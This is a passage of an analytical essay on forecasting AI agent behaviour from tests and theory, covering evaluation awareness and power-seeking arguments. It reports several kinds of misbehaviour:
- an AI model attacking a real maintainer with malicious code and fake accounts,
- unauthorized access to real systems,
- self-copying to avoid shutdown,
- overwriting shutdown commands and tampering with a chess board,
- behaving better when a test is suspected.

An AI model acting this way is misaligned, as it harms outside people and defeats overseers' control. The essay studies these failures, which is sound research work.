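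The simulated setting was therefore fairly convincing. But when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, models could still distinguish the record from everyday work, often because the stakes were so high. The test is still a fair guide if the agent will face high-stakes tasks in real use and they make it equally suspicious, because e₁ then equals e₂. This defense is reasonable but hard to check, because few models have yet done such work outside tests.

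AISI found no research sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody is checking would have produced the same result. Some of the models did consider that they might be in a test. When they could reason first, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility without prompting in 17.1% of the sabotage scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. AISI has since expanded the tests to 297 scenarios and still advises caution in interpreting the results.

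The company Reflection made a similar comparison for its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam mentioned being evaluated about as often in safety tests as on ordinary prompts, except in tests that included attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. That contrasts sharply with GPT-5.2, but the two companies used different tests, and Reflection's ordinary prompts came from WildChat, not from people using Beam. Reflection points out that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

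### What models say and what they do

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than simulating a deployment, but an incident in July 2026 shows why the answer may be of little use (AISI 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* calls such conditions deliberately permissive.

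Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

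Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the run just before that point, with simulated tools and no internet connection. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

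When given about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But even when given all 16, it went ahead with the attack in every run the researchers observed. An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack was far more effective, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and three models showed it clearly when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so its good behavior may partly be a product of the test.

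Records of the models' reasoning suggest that they often overlooked or explained away the harm during the task, rather than that they lied when they answered. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. When models argued about whether the maintainer was real, all of the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that Anthropic's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't test this.

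Part of the gap may arise because the question makes the model consider something it otherwise ignores while working. GPT-4 similarly played the Battle of the Sexes better once a prompt made it state its predictions. If this is right, requiring an agent to say who its next step might hurt before it takes that step should reduce the harm. Researchers could test this with the same restarted runs.

Models' answers can be unreliable on subjects other than hacking, too. Questionnaire answers were a poor guide to how models acted in *Agent-ValueBench*, and ChatGPT's denial about collusion didn't match how GPT-4 agents set prices. In one of Reflection's tests, Beam began copying itself outside the company's systems to finish a job before a planned shutdown, typically after acknowledging that this was not allowed. The purchasing manager should therefore use trial negotiations to check an agent's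 assurance that it never accepts a losing price.

A clear rule in the prompt may help more than an assurance, as the instruction not to attack did. But a clear rule is not reliable either, since the weakest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations sometimes broke the rule against losing contracts.

The runs that Järviniemi and colleagues restarted were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left the newer GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to be informative. Some misbehavior by models that believe they are in a test is still useful evidence, because that belief can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 believed it was in a test, but the maintainer was real. This means e₂ in the formula is not zero, so what an agent does when it suspects a test is part of what it will do in real use.

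### From common faults in chat to rare actions by agents

The replays worked fairly well for faults that occur a few times, or a few hundred times, in 100,000 replies. For much rarer faults, the sample can be too small. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Their search for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations found none, but even if it caught everything that appeared at least ten times, it could rule out only faults more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A slightly rarer fault could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

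It is also unclear what to count for agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same supplier. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

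Four cases in 481 million records is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but in most of those records the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. Three of the four cases came from an earlier search of about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in about one run in five. The three rates aren't strictly comparable, because AISI's test involved a newer model and Anthropic's figure for that test also covers less serious actions. Still, much of the difference probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity.

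A forecaster can estimate the two parts separately. If o is the share of real tasks that offer an opportunity, and m is how often the agent takes it, the real rate is

p = o · m

If one task in a million offers an opportunity for a behavior and the agent takes 20% of those opportunities, the behavior will occur on average once in five million tasks. A replay of a million tasks would most likely find nothing. A stress test that deliberately creates the opportunity needs only a few dozen runs to give a rough estimate of m, the share of opportunities the agent takes, and the firm can check its records to see how often such opportunities arise. Williams and colleagues similarly propose replaying mostly conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting for that selection.

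This works only if the stress test measures m correctly, and strategic behavior makes that difficult. An agent that invents facts out of carelessness will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, but one that pursues a goal its developers would reject has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects one. So m₁ − m₀ could be large in the cases where a wrong forecast would do the most harm, and the accuracy of the chat forecasts is therefore weak evidence about scheming. The graders also relied on the model's written reasoning to detect most kinds of dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept a model's bad justification for a harmful action, as one of Anthropic's monitors probably would have done in an earlier incident.

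A low m can also have a temporary cause, such as a model failing to notice a reason to break the rules. In the test where Beam copied itself, several other models scored zero because they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores reflect inattention as much as respect for rules, and a more capable version of one of these models might notice.

Reflection has also started to observe its agent, Beam, in real use. In a trial with Andon Labs that is still running, Beam manages a vending business in Reflection's New York office, where it chooses suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Spending caps and human approval for bank transfers limit the damage it can do, so the researchers count what it attempts as well as what it achieves. Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into simulations that it can replay many times with Beam and other models. Replaying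 one moment many times will give a good estimate of m for that moment, but a forecast for the whole business will need many different moments.

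## What can either method say about AI agents that do not exist yet?

An experiment measures one version of a model, which its developer will soon replace, so a company that tests its purchasing agent this spring may be using a different model by autumn. A derivation applies to any agent, existing or not, that meets its assumptions, so people who worry about far more capable agents have relied heavily on derivations. But it is hard to know whether those agents will meet the assumptions.

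### Drives that many goals share

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire resources that would help it win more. Neither reason depends much on the goal being chess. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

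The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, point out that Bostrom's definition combines two claims. The first is that things like survival and resources would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that most agents will therefore pursue them. The first can be true without the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Forecasting what agents will do requires the second claim. Predicting that AI agents will disempower humanity requires a still stronger one, that agents will pursue power no matter how much it harms everyone else.

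### Counting the options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. In a small example, an agent has two moves. The first leads to a single outcome, such as being shut down. The second lets the agent choose among three other outcomes. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are available only through the second move, so the second move is optimal with probability 3/4. If it offered 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100.

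Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over a range of goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single outcome is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4, so the second move also gives the agent more power.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. More generally, if the futures available after one move include a copy of those available after another, then under certain conditions the first move is better in at least as many assignments as the second. This is weaker than the 3/4 in the example, because "at least as many" allows a tie. A related result is that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future avoid shutdown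 under most assignments, because shutdown is a single state that they can never leave.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- **Optimality.** The agent finds the best possible plan for its goal.
- **A simple world.** There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- **Foresight.** The agent cares about later rewards. If it cared only about the next step, having more options afterward would make no difference.
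- **Symmetry among goals.** Every way of assigning the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet the first two, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. They only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others.

The forecast is very sensitive to the last assumption. If rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training has added 0.5 to the reward for shutdown, the probability that the second move is optimal falls from 75% to about 27%.

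The forecast also depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If shutdown in our example became nine states, in each of which the agent counts a different number of sheep, the highest reward would be in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The same argument would then predict that the agent lets itself be put to sleep, which would give designers an easy solution. I find it more plausible that the agent would see the nine states as practically the same. In that case, counting states is not a good way to predict what the agent would do, and this weakens the original forecast too.

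### Random goals and trained goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem from optimal agents to agents that make decisions in many other ways, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. Suppose the agent in the example picks an outcome by any rule based only on the rewards, even one that always selects the worst outcome. Averaged over all 24 assignments, it picks each outcome equally often, so it makes the second move three-quarters of the time.

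The harder objection is that developers don't assign goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Swapping the values Thorstad places on the two outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to assign values that favor crime, without making crime more likely. In the same way, the number of goals that favor avoiding shutdown is little evidence of which goal training will produce.

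*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) replies by assuming that training picks the agent's goal at random from the many that would have led to the same behavior in training. If nobody tried to shut the agent down during training, these goals will differ in how they value shutdown, so counting how many favor avoiding it is again relevant to predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

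This narrows the assumption but doesn't remove it. Training doesn't seem to pick at random among everything that fits the data. A network trained on a thousand addition examples could fit them in a vast number of ways that fail on new sums, yet such networks often learn to add. Thorstad's evidence that training instills better goals is also weak. GPT-4o said no when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, but Claude Mythos 5 also gave good answers about an attack that it then carried out.

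Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. Any two complete plans are then equally likely to be the better one. Gallow still finds three biases: toward plans that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's current desires, and toward having more choices later. None of these amounts to a general tendency to survive or to gather resources. For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin by pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

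Critics replied that even if two plans are equally likely to be best, most good plans may share a first step, such as improving one's technology. Gallow thought two biases then conflict, because the first step leads to more plans but those plans leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The bias toward keeping one's desires is also disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

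Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the idea has some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but nobody can safely test those agents.

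### Whether consistency determines behavior

These arguments mostly assume that advanced agents will pursue goals consistently. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed agents: their economic value, the possibility that training produces them by accident, and "coherence arguments".

A coherence argument starts from the fact that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to switch to a supplier it prefers. Someone could offer it these switches in a loop forever and collect a dollar each time. The conclusion is that an agent too capable to be exploited will act as if it maximizes expected utility.

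The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid exploitation without being able to rank all its options. Suppose it has no preference between A, which is cheap, and B, which is reliable, even when A is discounted by a dollar. It might then swap A at $39 for B, and later swap B for A at $40, losing a dollar. But it can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

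Even a perfectly coherent agent could do almost anything. A purchasing agent that accepts every first offer is maximizing a utility function that rewards accepting first offers. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second. The manager therefore can't derive a testable forecast from coherence alone.

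Defenders can reply that wasting money leaves an agent worse off whatever it wants, and that developers and customers will get rid of agents that do it. This argument is better, but it relies on selection rather than the logic of preferences.

### Selection by training and by the market

Developers keep the training changes that raise scores, and firms keep the agents that earn more. If this selection continues long enough, the surviving agents should be hard to exploit and play close to equilibrium, as captive chimpanzees did in the matching game, even if no agent works out the equilibrium by reasoning.

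How long this takes depends on how much more the better agents earn. Suppose one type of agent starts with 10% of the market, and each type's sales grow in proportion to its earnings. If this type earns 50% more than the others, it will have half the market after six rounds of selection. If it earns 5% more, it will need 45 rounds. At one round per quarter, that is more than eleven years, during which developers would replace the underlying models many times.

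Selection also favors traits that the selectors can observe. If users can't tell a good price from a bad one, as in Project Deal, their preferences do little to select for agents that bargain well. Where agents meet repeatedly, selection could lead to collusion as well as competition.

Evidence against the argument would include agents that lose money by departing from equilibrium and still gain market share, or successive models, trained for the same commercial work, that move away from a game's only equilibrium. The rise in cooperation among Google's models doesn't settle the matter, because nobody outside the company knows whether it selected them for anything like profit in these games. A more informative test would follow firms that replace agents based on recorded profits, and check whether their agents move closer to equilibrium than those of other firms.

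### How long an experiment stays useful

The alternative is to extrapolate from existing models, most simply by assuming that the next model will behave like the last. Affonso's cooperation rates allow a rough check of this assumption across two upgrades of OpenAI's Mini models and two of Google's Flash models.

| Forecast for the new version | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The old version's rate | 0.060 |
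| A guess of 50% | 0.064 |
| No cooperation | 0.139 |

The old experiment was clearly more accurate than the prediction of selfish behavior, but only slightly more accurate than a guess. It missed by 23 percentage points on average. A theory that was always within 24 points of the truth would have done better than even a perfect test of the old version.

Extending the trend helped a little. Its predictions for the third version in each family were off by 20 points for OpenAI and 8 for Google, while assuming no change would have been off by 32 and 28. But these are only two cases, and later releases did not follow either trend.

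Affonso singled out these families because they had changed so much, so other evidence may last longer. Anthropic's four leading models in the study all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. Some behaviors also vary less than others. On Affonso's index of risk-taking, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09, so a new model would probably score low too. A tester can estimate how long a result will last by running the same test on several past versions of a model and measuring how much the result changes from one version to the next.

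A test result can also become outdated when a firm trains the model further. Affonso cites research showing that training on a narrow task can cause misbehavior in unrelated areas. A firm that trains its purchasing agent on old contracts should therefore repeat all its tests, including those that have nothing to do with contracts.

### Building the agent one is worried about

Researchers can also create a model with a trait they fear future models will have. Thorstad describes two simple cases. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to harvest trees where there were many. In new surroundings, it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest.

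These experiments show that training can produce a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere, but not how often this will happen in large language models. Thorstad fairly objects that the agents were very simple.

Such models may be more useful for checking tests than for forecasting. If researchers train a model to conceal a goal and their test for hidden goals doesn't detect it, failing to find a hidden goal in a new model would be little evidence that it has none. If the test does detect it, the test works for at least one kind of hidden goal, though a goal that arises by accident may look different.

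### Checking the predictions against current models

Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for the kind of behavior Omohundro predicted. They put seven leading models in charge of a realistic Linux computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks in total, under four conditions. They looked for self-preservation, attempts to gain autonomy or resources, changes to the environment, and concealment. They used human judgments to correct for grading errors and estimated that each model's rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test detected the power-seeking every time.

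This is evidence against a strong drive for power in current models doing ordinary work. It doesn't refute Turner and colleagues' theorem, which gives no rate for such tasks and assumes goals that these models may not have. Power-seeking that someone has openly requested is also easier to detect than power-seeking that a model hides. The test averaged 400 tasks per model, which is fairly small for detecting a rare behavior. A model that never sought power in 400 tasks could still do so in up to about 0.7% of such tasks, or 7,000 times in a million.

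Azarm and Wei found that other problems were more pronounced. One was specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose. Another was resistance to having its goals changed. This fits Gallow's analysis better than Omohundro's, since Gallow derived a bias toward keeping one's desires but none toward acquiring resources. But a model might also resist simply because it gives more weight to its first instructions than to later ones.

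Summerfield and colleagues describe two other tests that resemble Omohundro's chess robot example. In one, agents playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their favor, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models received an instruction to shut down partway through a series of math problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

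Omohundro's argument predicts that a model will resist shutdown in order to finish its work. A tester could check this by also sending the shutdown instruction after the last problem, when the model has nothing left to do. If the model resists just as often then, the argument doesn't explain its behavior.

A tester could use Turner and colleagues' theorem to design a different test. Over many tasks, the tester could offer a model two moves, one that always leads to a single outcome and a second that leaves open a varying number of outcomes. Agents with random goals would choose the second move half the time when it leads to one outcome, two-thirds of the time when it leads to two, and three-quarters of the time when it leads to three. If the model chooses the second move at the same rate however many outcomes the tester adds, counting options is a poor way to forecast what that model will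 do.
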